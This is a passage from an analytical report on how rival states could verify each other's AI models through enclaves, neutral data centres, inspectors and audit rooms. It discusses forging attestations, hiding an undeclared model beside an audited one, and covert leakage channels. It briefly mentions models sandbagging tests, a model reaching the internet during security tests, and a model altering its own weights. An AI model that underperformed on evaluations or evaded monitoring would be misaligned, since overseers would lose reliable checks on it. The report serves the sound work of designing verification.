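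1. **Scope.** They list the questions, the hashes of the models, the permitted experiments and the dates. Examiners need a right to ask for more data if a sample turns out to be incomplete. Anthropic has a separate agreement with METR about incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during security tests. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and runs for eight weeks, with an extension if both agree. It also permits employees to share confidential information, a useful protection given that one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October linked the dismissal to contact with METR.

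2. **Accounts.** Each named examiner gets a personal account with only the permissions that the job requires. Tlaie and Farrell's list of threats includes spies from a hostile state, but also an evaluator who stores a password carelessly and a key that someone posts online by accident. Access should therefore expire quickly and work only from agreed machines. They also recommend training in handling secrets, rules on conflicts of interest, and confidentiality contracts with penalties that leave whistleblowers protected.

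3. **Logging.** The system records every command and every file an examiner opens. Tlaie and Farrell suggest storing such records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter afterwards. Two parties can manage with something simpler: each keeps a copy of the log, and each entry includes a hash of the previous one. The log should contain hashes of B's questions instead of their text, or A could read them there.

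4. **Output review.** Examiners work on an isolated network, and a reviewer from A checks whatever leaves it. Tlaie and Farrell also propose limiting the speed of the connection. The trillion-weight model from the earlier calculation could leave over a ten-gigabit link in 27 minutes. At one megabit per second, it would take 185 days. The reviewer still has to read the notes for training secrets, which can be short. A deadline of two working days would stop the review from becoming a veto by delay.

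5. **Publication.** The examiners may always report the agreed verdict, the requests A refused and whether redactions removed evidence important to their conclusions. A may remove secrets of the kinds listed in the agreement, but it may not change the verdict.

6. **Disputes.** If the examiners think a redaction conceals a breach, a person whom both sides have already accepted reads the passage at A's site and decides. The release waits until then, so this step needs a deadline too.

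Tlaie and Farrell considered visits to the owner's site the most secure form of evaluation, but thought they were not yet feasible internationally because no agency existed to organise them. METR's work in 2026 shows that such visits are practical when a company agrees, but not that China would admit American examiners or that the United States would admit Chinese ones.

### What B could accept from a rival

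A can promise not to look at B's questions, or to delete the logs. An evaluator that has worked with A for a long time might reasonably accept that, but B can't check whether A keeps its promise. B could hide 400 real questions among 40,000 decoys, but A could train its next model to fail all of them. B could prevent that by using each question only once, but A would still collect the questions, which would reveal some of what B knows about weapons.

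New questions don't stop A from cheating during the test. A could use a filter to send any question about pathogens to a weaker model, or connect B to the weaker model from the start. A's word that it has connected the right model is again useful only to someone who already trusts A.

Once the model is public, B can check it by buying access under other names and comparing the answers. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used statistical comparisons of this kind to test 31 commercial services that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them did not match those from the weights Meta had published. B can do this without A's help, but only after the release, and it cannot test a model that A keeps for its army.

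Examiners can also rerun a sample of recorded questions on the declared model and check whether the answers match. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting it co-hosted in May, describes a prototype that allows for the small differences between runs on AI chips. According to the summary, current methods could also prove which version of a model is running. B would still need to trust the machine that reruns the questions and the records it uses.

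A can also end B's access at any time. Within one country, a law can require a company to continue access, and a contract can impose penalties if both parties accept the court's jurisdiction. For rival states, the agreement could instead treat lost access as a failed test and bar A from releasing the model. B could tell that access had ended without having to trust A. This rule would give A a reason to keep cooperating as long as it wants the agreement to survive.

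B can therefore protect itself fairly well against suddenly losing access, and partly against a swapped model. But it cannot keep its questions secret while they pass through a computer that A controls. To keep them secret, the test has to run somewhere A can neither watch nor interfere. The smallest such place available is a secure enclave inside a chip.

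## Running the check inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave depends on two keys inside the chip. The chip derives one from secret numbers its maker burned in, and uses it to sign attestations (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). It creates the other when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

Companies usually use secure enclaves to keep the owner of a rented computer from seeing what they run on it. A and B also need protection from each other, since both will put secrets into the same enclave.

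### One audit from start to finish

In the running example, an audit could follow the steps below, which combine the procedure of Trask and colleagues with the one proposed in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

1. A and B read the testing program and the stripped-down operating system beneath it. Each then builds both from the same source code. If the build process is exact enough, they get identical files, so both know which hashes the chip should report.
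2. One of them starts the enclave. Each layer of software hashes the next before starting it. The enclave also creates a fresh pair of keys: a public one, with which anyone can encrypt a message to it, and a private one that never leaves its memory.
3. A and B each send the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes and the enclave's public key. The number shows that the report is new, and the public key ties it to this particular enclave.
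4. A and B check the report separately. They want a valid certificate from the chip's maker, the hashes they calculated themselves and a version of the chip's internal software with no known holes.
5. Both have already uploaded their files in encrypted form. Each now encrypts its decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it. A side that found something wrong in step 4 keeps its key, and its files stay unreadable.
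6. The enclave decrypts the files, hashes them and compares the results with the commitments that A and B made in March. It then puts the 400 questions to the model, with no connection to the outside.
7. At the agreed time, the enclave releases the verdict together with the hashes of the weights, questions and program. The chip signs the whole statement.
8. The enclave shuts down, and its memory key disappears.

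The last step erases the data by destroying the keys. The machine's host may still have the encrypted files, so the encryption has to hold for as long as the secrets matter. The host can also switch the enclave off at any time, which Trask and colleagues describe as its only special privilege. If A is the host, it might do this when it expects a bad result, so the agreement should count an interrupted run as one of A's permitted attempts. If B is the host, A should get another run.

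A may not want B to read the whole program, because companies closely guard their inference code, the specialised software that runs large models efficiently. Trask and colleagues propose letting A black out the sensitive parts. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding tables of numbers, and none that can send data out. B can then be fairly confident that the hidden code won't leak the questions. A could still use that code to run the model below full strength, because ordinary arithmetic is enough to spoil an answer.

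The signed verdict applies to one file of weights. To link it to the model that people use, Schnabl and colleagues also serve the public from an enclave. This enclave fetches the audit result from a public log, hashes the weights it has loaded and stops if the hash doesn't match the audited one. Each user gets a signed statement linking the reply to the audited weights. B's agents could buy ordinary accounts and collect these statements without telling A who they are.

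Some companies are building similar services for commercial reasons. Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, mentions joint projects between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, but finds a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. B cannot use this check on a model that A runs on ordinary machines, or on one that only A's army can access.

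### From a small public model to a secret one

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran it in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves on four processor cores, without a graphics chip. To save memory, they stored the weights at 4 bits each instead of 16. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

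The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, so 400 answers of 2,000 tokens each would take five days. Four processor cores without an enclave produced 2.04 tokens per second and a graphics chip produced 202, so nearly all the slowdown came from doing without the graphics chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the processor without an enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip, but by their own prices that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. The ratio for the enclave is about 48.

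A could accept five days, but B should worry about the compression. The design can prove that the compressed file came from A's full model, but not that the two would get the same score. On the general knowledge test, the compressed model got 51.4% right, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip. If A's full model scored 23% on B's questions, a drop of that size would lower the compressed copy's score enough for it to pass.

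Enclaves can now include graphics chips. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Nvidia's H100 has offered this as a standard feature since June 2024. The pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute that year used an H100 but involved nothing secret. It ran GPT-2, which had long been public, on a test with five rows. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the session took 28 minutes. Moving files and computing took only 71 seconds, and preparing and approving the code took the rest, even though the participants were on good terms and all on the same call.

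On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Isaac, Messing and Lum. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model with secret weights, on a single H100. The prompts came from MLCommons, a consortium that writes AI benchmarks. No model had processed them before, and some concerned chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

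This is probably the closest public match to the running example, but rivals would need stricter terms. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's responses, whereas A would hesitate to let B's experts read hundreds of its model's answers about weapons. If each question has one right answer, a program inside the enclave can mark the responses so that nobody has to read them.

AVERI also had to rely on Google to run the cloud, and on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. Replacing all the proprietary parts of Gemini's inference code would have been too much work, so outsiders could not inspect everything that ran. They also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this, and say that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. B should not accept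 the same arrangement from A, because if A controls the code, the site and the attestation service, it can fake most of what B is trying to check.

### Models that need many chips

Leading models don't fit on one chip. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* called scale the central limitation of enclaves, because those on graphics chips did not yet support several chips at once. Tests published in the following months showed enclaves working across several chips in a single machine.

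In one of them, the Brussels policy group Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight Nvidia H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the demonstration in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, published on the website of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform and has an interest in its success. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the demonstration could show that the method works at this size but not that it would protect a valuable secret.

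To let examiners see more than the model's answers, Pour Demain used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations while it runs. Enclave mode slowed the model by 33–38% with the tool attached, but slowed GLM-5.1 by only 6.7% without it. The tool causes most of the extra slowdown indirectly. Normally the processor records the sequence of operations for each token once, and the graphics chip replays it on a single instruction. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so the processor has to send the operations one by one, and in an enclave each of them crosses an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a redesigned tool could avoid part of this slowdown.

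*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, similarly calls the enclave hardware ready for production but says developers still have to build and test the tools for examining a model's internals. Its proposed design also limits what can leave the enclave.

Ordinary question-and-answer tests lose less speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs on the same eight Nvidia B200 chips with the protection on and off. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 3% of its speed on eight chips and 1.5% on four. The loss rose to about 14% when answers were short, because encryption mainly slows the stage in which the model reads the question. Badly configured software lost 30–40%, and training lost 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai,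 a confidential computing company, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

The protected MiniMax model produced about 2,500 tokens per second. At that rate, it would generate 400 answers in about five minutes, while the Cambridge prototype would take five days. So speed is no longer a serious objection to this kind of test.

Memory is still an obstacle for the largest models. Eight B200 chips have 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory in total, while a trillion weights at 16 bits each need 2,000 gigabytes. A could store the weights at 8 bits, but then B would want the released model to use the 8-bit version too. Otherwise the test has to run on several machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this setup, but they explain that it is harder because enclave mode blocks the direct route between a graphics chip's memory and the network, so data must take a slower path through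 the processors at both ends. A new hardware standard could restore the direct route, but it was not yet shipping on their system. Trask and colleagues also leave clusters of machines for future work.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Even if the hardware works perfectly and the attestation is genuine, B could still get a misleading answer. Gloria Z (2026) explains why in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a personal analysis written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

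An attestation covers only what the chip hashes, which may leave out settings the program takes from outside, such as a configuration file or options typed in when it starts. If one of those settings limits answers to five tokens, a capable model may fail nearly every question even though the program's hash matches what B expected. Gloria Z thinks gaps of this kind may be the most likely way for the whole approach to fail, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed them in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave design. Tinfoil addresses this by having the chip measure the configuration file at the start too.

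Hashing the weights requires the same care. If the hash doesn't fix the order of the numbers, or if the program calculates it before a later step changes the weights, two models that behave differently could have the same hash. A and B should write down exactly which bytes go into the hash and when the program calculates it.

Software can also change after it has loaded. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt at once if a model tried to alter its own weights or the software around it, because the hash would no longer match. That would require the system to keep measuring while the test runs. An ordinary attestation records what the machine loaded at the start. Gloria Z notes that someone who later breaks into the operating system can alter files without changing that record.

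Code can also be wrong even when it loads correctly. In a harmless case from the Cambridge prototype, the compressed model's score rose from 51.4% to 57.4% when Schnabl and colleagues left out answers that their program could not read. Those six points are more than the distance from the 20% line to either edge of the unclear band that A and B agreed on. B could not tell from a valid signature that an overly strict marking routine had produced the pass, so it has to catch such errors beforehand, when it reads the program and tries it on public models.

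Finally, an attestation describes only one enclave on the hardware. The software that divides a physical computer into virtual machines can start another virtual machine beside the enclave. The two are isolated from each other, so the enclave can't report what the other machine is running. A could therefore show B a perfect audit while running an undeclared model on the same computers.

Even a small hidden share of computing capacity can matter. Suppose A has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and diverts 1% of this capacity, or 10¹⁷ operations per second. If the chips run at full speed, never waiting for data, the diverted share performs 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A draft treaty from MIRI would forbid training a model with more operations than that. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, reaching this limit would take about 289 days.

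Using a finished model requires much less computing. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. In theory, the same 1% could produce 500,000 tokens per second, and even a tenth of that would be enough to serve many users, so A could use an undeclared model without waiting 116 days.

B could compare the declared work with the data centre's electricity use and network traffic. It could also send a chip a calculation that needs the declared weights, with a deadline too short to meet unless the weights are already in the chip's memory. Gloria Z lists these methods but says there is no settled design for proving that declarations are complete.

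### A record of broken enclaves

The protection inside the chip has failed repeatedly. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, has compiled a timeline that includes several of these cases.

| Date | Name of the attack or flaw | Products affected | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Downfall | Intel SGX | Intel issued an update |
| 2023 | CacheWarp | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD issued an update |
| 2024 | Heckler and TDXdown | Intel TDX; Heckler also affected AMD SEV-SNP | Software fixes |
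| February 2025 | A flaw in how AMD chips check their own internal software, found by Google | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD issued an update |
| Autumn 2025 | WireTap and Battering RAM | Intel SGX; Battering RAM also affected AMD SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD said their products do not aim to stop physical attacks |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through them, Nvidia's attestation | Intel and AMD published advisories but planned no fix |

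In 2024, researchers also described HyperTheft, an attack that recovered a model's weights from an enclave. For A, losing the weights would be the worst outcome of an audit.

TEE.fail is the most awkward case for the running example because it affected the products that the recent trials depend on. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix had physical access to the machines and used equipment costing about $1,000 to obtain the keys that sign attestations, SC Media reported. SecurityWeek explains that Nvidia's protection relies on an Intel or AMD enclave in the main processor, so a break there undermines the graphics chip's attestation too. Someone with such a key can produce a valid-looking report for a program that is not running in an enclave.

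The makers can reasonably say they never promised more. Nvidia's paper on the H100 lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" among the attacks it doesn't cover, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. But customers sometimes overlook this exception. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* repeats a warning from the news site Ars Technica that cloud services, finance and defence contractors all rely heavily on these products.

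Updates helped with most of the earlier flaws, so step 4 of the audit includes the version of the chip's internal software. A and B can then refuse any attestation from a chip that lacks the latest update. This check doesn't protect against a weakness that the maker has decided not to fix, or one that only an intelligence service knows about.

### Why a state is a harder host

Vendors design enclaves mainly against a dishonest administrator or an intruder who gets in through software. The cloud company's guards, cameras and locked cages are supposed to stop anyone who tries to open the machine. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, vendors gave up resistance to physical attack so that enclaves would slow computation less, and they sell enclaves together with cloud operators. This makes commercial sense because a cloud company that stole from its customers would soon lose them.

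If A houses the machine, A also employs the guards. It can keep the machine for months, buy identical ones to practise on and have a national laboratory work on them. It may also be able to compel the firm that runs the site to cooperate. University researchers publish the attacks they find and the makers respond, but A would keep a successful attack secret, and B would go on accepting the attestations.

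Trask and colleagues say that a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave, but TEE.fail suggests that a determined host might do so alone. A state can also collude more easily with a chip maker under its jurisdiction, so it matters who holds the chip makers' keys.

The damage depends on who hosts the machine. If A hosts it and can forge attestations, B reveals its questions to A and gets back a meaningless signed pass. If B hosts it and can read the enclave's memory, B gets A's weights. A's loss would be worse, because B can write new questions. A therefore has the stronger reason to insist on hosting, but B would then have good reason to doubt every pass.

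Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. A forger would then have to defeat all of them, but a thief would need to defeat only one to steal the weights. Suppose two makers' enclaves each have an independent 10% chance of being secretly broken. There is a 1% chance that both are broken, which would let someone forge both results, and a 19% chance that at least one is, which would expose A's weights. Compared with using a single enclave, this lowers the risk for B but raises it for A.

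Gloria Z thinks most of the security flaws can be fixed, given years of attacks by friendly researchers and chip designs that outsiders can inspect. But a company gains little from defending its product against a hostile state, so A and B can't count on companies to do this work. They can make physical attacks much harder today by guarding the site together, so that neither side is ever alone with the machine.

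## Building a data centre that neither side controls alone

Harack and colleagues extend joint guarding from one machine to a whole site, the neutral data centre.

The running example needs little computing, so the data centre can be small. Two machines, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, have enough memory for a trillion weights at 16 bits and would fit in one room. The building, guards and inspections would probably cost much more than the chips.

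### From the foundations to the verdict

Engineers from both A and B should watch the data centre's construction from the start, to keep either side from hiding devices in the building. In the 1980s the United States discovered listening devices inside the structure of its new embassy in Moscow. Soviet workers had cast parts of the building away from the site, where no American was watching. The United States stopped the work in 1985 and eventually replaced the top floors with new ones that American workers built from imported materials. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects nuclear plants during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. A and B could convert an existing building instead, but Harack and colleagues warn that checking all of it might cost as much as the conversion saves.

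Inspectors from both sides then check every machine and cable against the agreed plan. They come back when someone wants to replace a part, when one side suspects tampering, and on random dates. Between visits, cameras, microphones and motion sensors watch for anyone touching the hardware. These sensors must not be too sensitive, because a chip's power use, measured a thousand times a second, can reveal the data it is processing.

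In normal operation, nothing goes in or out unless both sides agree. The safest version of the site has no outside connection, so couriers bring the encrypted files and deliver the decryption keys separately. But then the cameras can't send pictures to A and B, who have to rely on the people they have posted there. If they prefer a connection, the equipment at the boundary can encrypt every outgoing file with a key from each side, so neither can read a stolen copy alone.

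The scheme also requires inspection of a second site, A's own data centre. There, enclaves or devices on the network cables hash the models and data that A uses, and both sides keep the hashes. When A later sends its weights to the neutral site, the machines there hash them again and compare the results. A match shows B that the weights came from A's working computers, which the test alone cannot show. This is a serious drawback for A, because it must accept B's inspectors at home even though it sends its weights abroad.

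If A's army refuses to reveal where its computers are, Harack and colleagues suggest putting them in a shipping container, which both sides inspect before A takes it wherever it likes. The container keeps sending hashes through A's network, which hides the container's location. B might still find it by setting off a small earthquake and noting exactly when the container's motion sensors react. Harack and colleagues offer countermeasures, such as less precise sensors, but call the whole idea highly speculative.

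B's questions enter the neutral site under the same rules as A's weights. The test runs inside an enclave, so the staff can't read either secret, and both sides receive the verdict. The machines then erase everything. To check this, inspectors can fill the memory with random numbers and ask for some of them back, since a machine that had secretly kept the weights would not have room for all the numbers. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of chips and hours for their disks. This check shows only that these machines no longer hold the weights, so A still has to trust the guards and the inspections to ensure that no copy has left the building.

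Harack and colleagues also concede that the scheme cannot, by itself, verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet. This is a large gap because many models now search the web while they answer. A and B could load a saved collection of web pages onto the machines, but a model might be more dangerous with access to the live web.

### Whose soil

| Site | Main advantage | Main danger |
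|---|---|---|
| A's territory | A can watch everyone and everything that approaches its weights | A may interfere with the test or steal B's questions |
| B's territory | B can be surer that the test is honest | B may steal the weights |
| An embassy-like site in A's territory, with B's guards | B controls the rooms | A controls the roads, power and visas, and can storm the building |
| A neutral state | Neither side is at home | The host may close or seize the site, or give in to pressure from one side |

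Harack and colleagues think a neutral state is probably one of the best places overall to host the data centre, with A and B still controlling it together. If A were showing that a secret military model met some generic rule, A would have much more to lose than B, so there would be a reason to let A host. In the running example, B's questions are sensitive too, so neither side is likely to let the other host.

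The host would gain some bargaining power if the agreement depended on its building. Having several sites in different countries would remove most of that power, because A and B could move the next test elsewhere. The spare sites can stand empty until needed, so adding them wouldn't require more copies of the weights.

A host also takes on a security risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. A test site with two machines has few chips to destroy, but a third state that wanted the agreement to fail might still attack it.

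### If a party leaves or the host takes the building

When Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the staff shredded as many secret papers as they could. The Iranians spent years piecing the strips together and published the results. Encrypting computer files works better than shredding paper, because destroying the key takes a fraction of a second and leaves the files unreadable.

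Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or physically destroy every device with a memory, without asking the other. In the running example, a wipe would do little harm. A still has its weights at home, B still has its questions, and both have the hashes, so they can repeat the test at another site. But A might wipe the machines because it expects its model to fail the test, so the rule for an interrupted enclave run should apply to wipes too.

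A host's soldiers might reach the staff before anyone can give the order to erase the machines' keys. The machines could therefore erase them automatically unless both sides keep confirming that all is well. Both sides would then have to accept some false alarms, since a broken cable could end a test.

In an orderly exit, each side erases its own files and the inspectors check the machines before anyone removes them. B keeps the verdicts it has already received, and nobody can erase what the staff remember. Losing the machines would hardly matter at this scale, because they would cost about a million dollars.

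If A and B also trained and ran models there, a state that left the agreement would lose the computers it had placed abroad, which Harack and colleagues see as a benefit. The two sides could gradually move more of their computing to neutral ground, in equal steps, so that each would lose more by leaving. The host would then be guarding machines that were much more tempting to seize, so they might need a lock that stops them working if they are taken, like the codes on many nuclear weapons. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to agree to this now, when both want as much computing power as possible at home.

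### Assessors who may have to stay

Sometimes the program's result won't settle the matter, for instance if B suspects that the model is failing on purpose. Harack and colleagues propose sending human assessors into the site, where they see only the material that A agrees to show them. For each judgment, the assessors send out a single bit indicating whether A has complied. They might even signal it with a flag visible from far outside the building.

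The inspectors can wipe a computer afterwards, but assessors will remember what they saw. A moderate precaution would be to ban assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, they would live and work for years in isolated places that A has checked. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases and would reserve it for disputes that might otherwise destroy the agreement. They suggest showing the most sensitive material early in the term, so that assessors can do less sensitive work while their travel is still restricted.

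It is unclear whether anyone would take this job, though people do accept confinement in other jobs. The teachers who write China's university entrance exam live in seclusion for weeks until the students have sat it, and winter crews in Antarctica cannot leave for months. But they know roughly when they will go home. Exam questions also stop being secret on the day of the exam, while A's training methods might stay valuable for several years.

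The moderate version looks possible if the pay is good. Paying six assessors $1 million a year each, for one year of work and three years under the ban, would cost $24 million, which two large states can easily afford. The damage to the assessors' careers would be harder to compensate. The best candidates do leading work in a field that changes every few months, and after three years away they would know little about the newest models. A ban on working for any state, if taken literally, would also keep them out of public universities. Retired experts would mind less, but their knowledge may already be out of date.

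But probably only a few people would accept the extreme version, in which assessors are confined, and even they might change their minds. The agreement would need rules for an assessor who falls ill, has a dying parent or wants to leave, since most countries don't let employers confine their staff.

Baker and colleagues mention AI auditors as an alternative, because the parties can wipe an AI system's memory. When METR investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer, an AI model already did most of the reading. A and B would still have to agree on a model that neither had secretly trained to take its side, and A could hide text in its files to mislead the auditor.

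### A small room inside A's own data centre

Cankaya proposes a design in which A's secrets never leave A's building, even in encrypted form. B makes the same random spot checks of network traffic as in the design by Cankaya and colleagues, but A feeds the chosen records into a sealed audit room on site.

The room contains three small groups of computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Each group checks the records against the hashes, repeats the original computation and determines whether the agreement allowed it. A verdict leaves the room only if all three agree. Cankaya thinks the room might need only three server racks.

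B's requests reach the room through an optical fibre with a laser at B's end and only a light detector at the other, so no message can travel back. Results leave by another fibre. On the way, A's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back into light, which removes anything hidden in the original's colour or timing. A glass splitter returns a copy to the sending computer, so that computer can check that A hasn't changed the message.

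A repeated computation may fail to match the original because A cheated, because A's records were incomplete or because something broke. The number of requests a chip processed together can change the rounding, so A has to record that number. B's computers could also cause a fault on purpose, since B would learn one bit from the resulting silence. The two sides therefore need a limit on faults and a procedure for investigating them. Cankaya has not worked out either in detail.

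Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating but often miss rare cheating. If A used a forbidden model for one request in a million, 10,000 checks would have only about a 1% chance of catching it.

In the running example, the audit room works well for checking that the model A has released is the one that passed. But A could learn B's secret questions if B used them there, because A may watch the fibre that leads into the room and A's own computers there receive every input. A and B could run the weapons test at the neutral site and use the audit room for the later checks.

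Cankaya wants the added equipment to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with 200,000 chips at $30,000 each, 1% would be $60 million. Nobody has yet shown that a working system can meet these goals.

Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters", which divide the work more simply. B supplies, guards and operates a small group of computers in an inner room. A controls the space around it, where it can block radio signals with a metal cage, supervise B's operators and search them when they leave. The cluster stands away from A's data centre, unlike the audit room. Each side guards against what it fears, but A has to put its secrets on computers that only B trusts, and a bribed guard might leak them. Baker and colleagues list these clusters among the infrastructure that still needs to be built, and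 give no price.

### Keeping out the best attackers

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre but also raise the strongest objection to it. They write that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that joint inspection makes these problems harder to solve. They believe that no civilian AI data centre today could withstand a serious attack by a state with capable hackers, and that fixing this will take years of intense work.

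A's weights already sit in data centres with this weakness, so B's hackers may be able to steal them even if the two sides never make an agreement. A small site with no internet connection should be easier to defend than one that serves millions of users. But B's staff work at the neutral site, and B knows when the weights will arrive. Attackers can also reach a site that is not connected to the internet. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant that had no such connection.

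Stuxnet only had to get in, but someone stealing data also has to get it out. Cankaya thinks designers can realistically keep hidden signals, such as faint radio emissions, below a few thousand bits per second, but can't eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, a trillion weights at 16 bits each would take about 500 years to leak, a ten-page training recipe would take four minutes, and 400 questions of 500 characters each would take less than half an hour. An imperfect building could therefore protect the weights from this kind of leak, but not the shorter secrets, and it wouldn't stop a guard from carrying out a drive.

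Cankaya argues that deterrence makes the problem more manageable, because a state that wants to keep the agreement must escape detection on every attempt. This helps deter A and B, though both could practise in secret on a copy of the site. It does much less to deter a third state that has no agreement to lose. A could reasonably start with an older model whose theft would do little harm, and send its best model only after the site has withstood determined attacks by friendly testers.

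Some of this testing has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by the hardware engineering firm Amodo after AI company employees called for verification tools in July 2026, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the computations. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team of friendly attackers decides what to test there and publishes the results, including failures. Neither project is jointly controlled by two rival states, and both use Nvidia chips, which a Chinese verifier might not accept because the company is American.

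## Whose hardware both sides could accept

Before B sends anything to an enclave, it checks a certificate in which the chip's maker vouches for the key that signs the attestations. But anyone who holds the maker's signing key can write such a certificate for any key, including one that has never been inside a chip. Gloria Z considers this problem of key provenance the hardest part of enclave hardware to accept.

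Suppose A's government has obtained the chip maker's signing key. It creates a new key on a laptop and certifies it as belonging to a server chip. It uses the new key to sign a report containing B's random number and the hash of the program B approved. The report passes all of B's checks, so B sends the key that unlocks its questions, and A reads them on the laptop. The laptop also signs a passing result for a model that never ran. If B's government held the signing key, it could get A's weights in the same way.

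The researchers who broke commercial enclaves needed physical access to a machine to extract its key, but a government that can give orders to the manufacturer could have it hand over keys without that access.

### Who holds the keys

Each maker certifies its own chips.

| Maker | Enclave product | Who vouches for a chip's key |
|---|---|---|
| Intel (United States) | SGX and TDX | Intel's root certificate authority |
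| AMD (United States) | SEV-SNP | An AMD root key signs an intermediate key, which signs one for each chip |
| Nvidia (United States) | Confidential computing on the H100 and later chips | Nvidia's certificate authority, for a key that Nvidia burns into each chip |
| Hygon (China) | CSV | A Hygon root key, through a chain much like AMD's |
| Huawei (China) | Enclaves on its Kunpeng processors | Huawei |

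Customers have to trust what the makers say about how they handle these secrets. For SGX, Intel generated one secret for each chip at its own facility and kept a record of it to recognise the chip later. Intel says each chip creates a second secret itself, which Intel never learns.

Hygon's chain resembles AMD's because Hygon's processors derive from the Zen design, which AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016. Hygon supports China's own encryption standards and holds its own root key. Huawei builds its enclaves on TrustZone, an isolation feature from the British company Arm. Either company's hardware would give a Chinese verifier a root of trust under Chinese law, but Washington could object to it for the same reason that Beijing objects to Nvidia.

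Forgery would be harder to hide if makers published every certificate in a public log. A and B would refuse any certificate missing from the log and compare the number of entries with the number of chips sold. A physical unclonable function would also help, by deriving the key from tiny random differences between chips so that the maker doesn't have to burn one in. Someone would still have to record which key belongs to which chip, and both sides would want to watch this being done. Harack and colleagues say serious questions remain open about the security of all these kinds of on-chip key.

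### The H20 dispute and location checks

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called back-door security risks in the H20. Nvidia had designed the chip for sale in China under American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to include tracking, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

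Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they have no kill switches either, and that adding one would give hackers a weakness to exploit. The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, and Nvidia had no accepted way to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contained no back door or kill switch.

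Later that month, the press reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on it. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in China. That made the H20 less important commercially but did not resolve the accusation.

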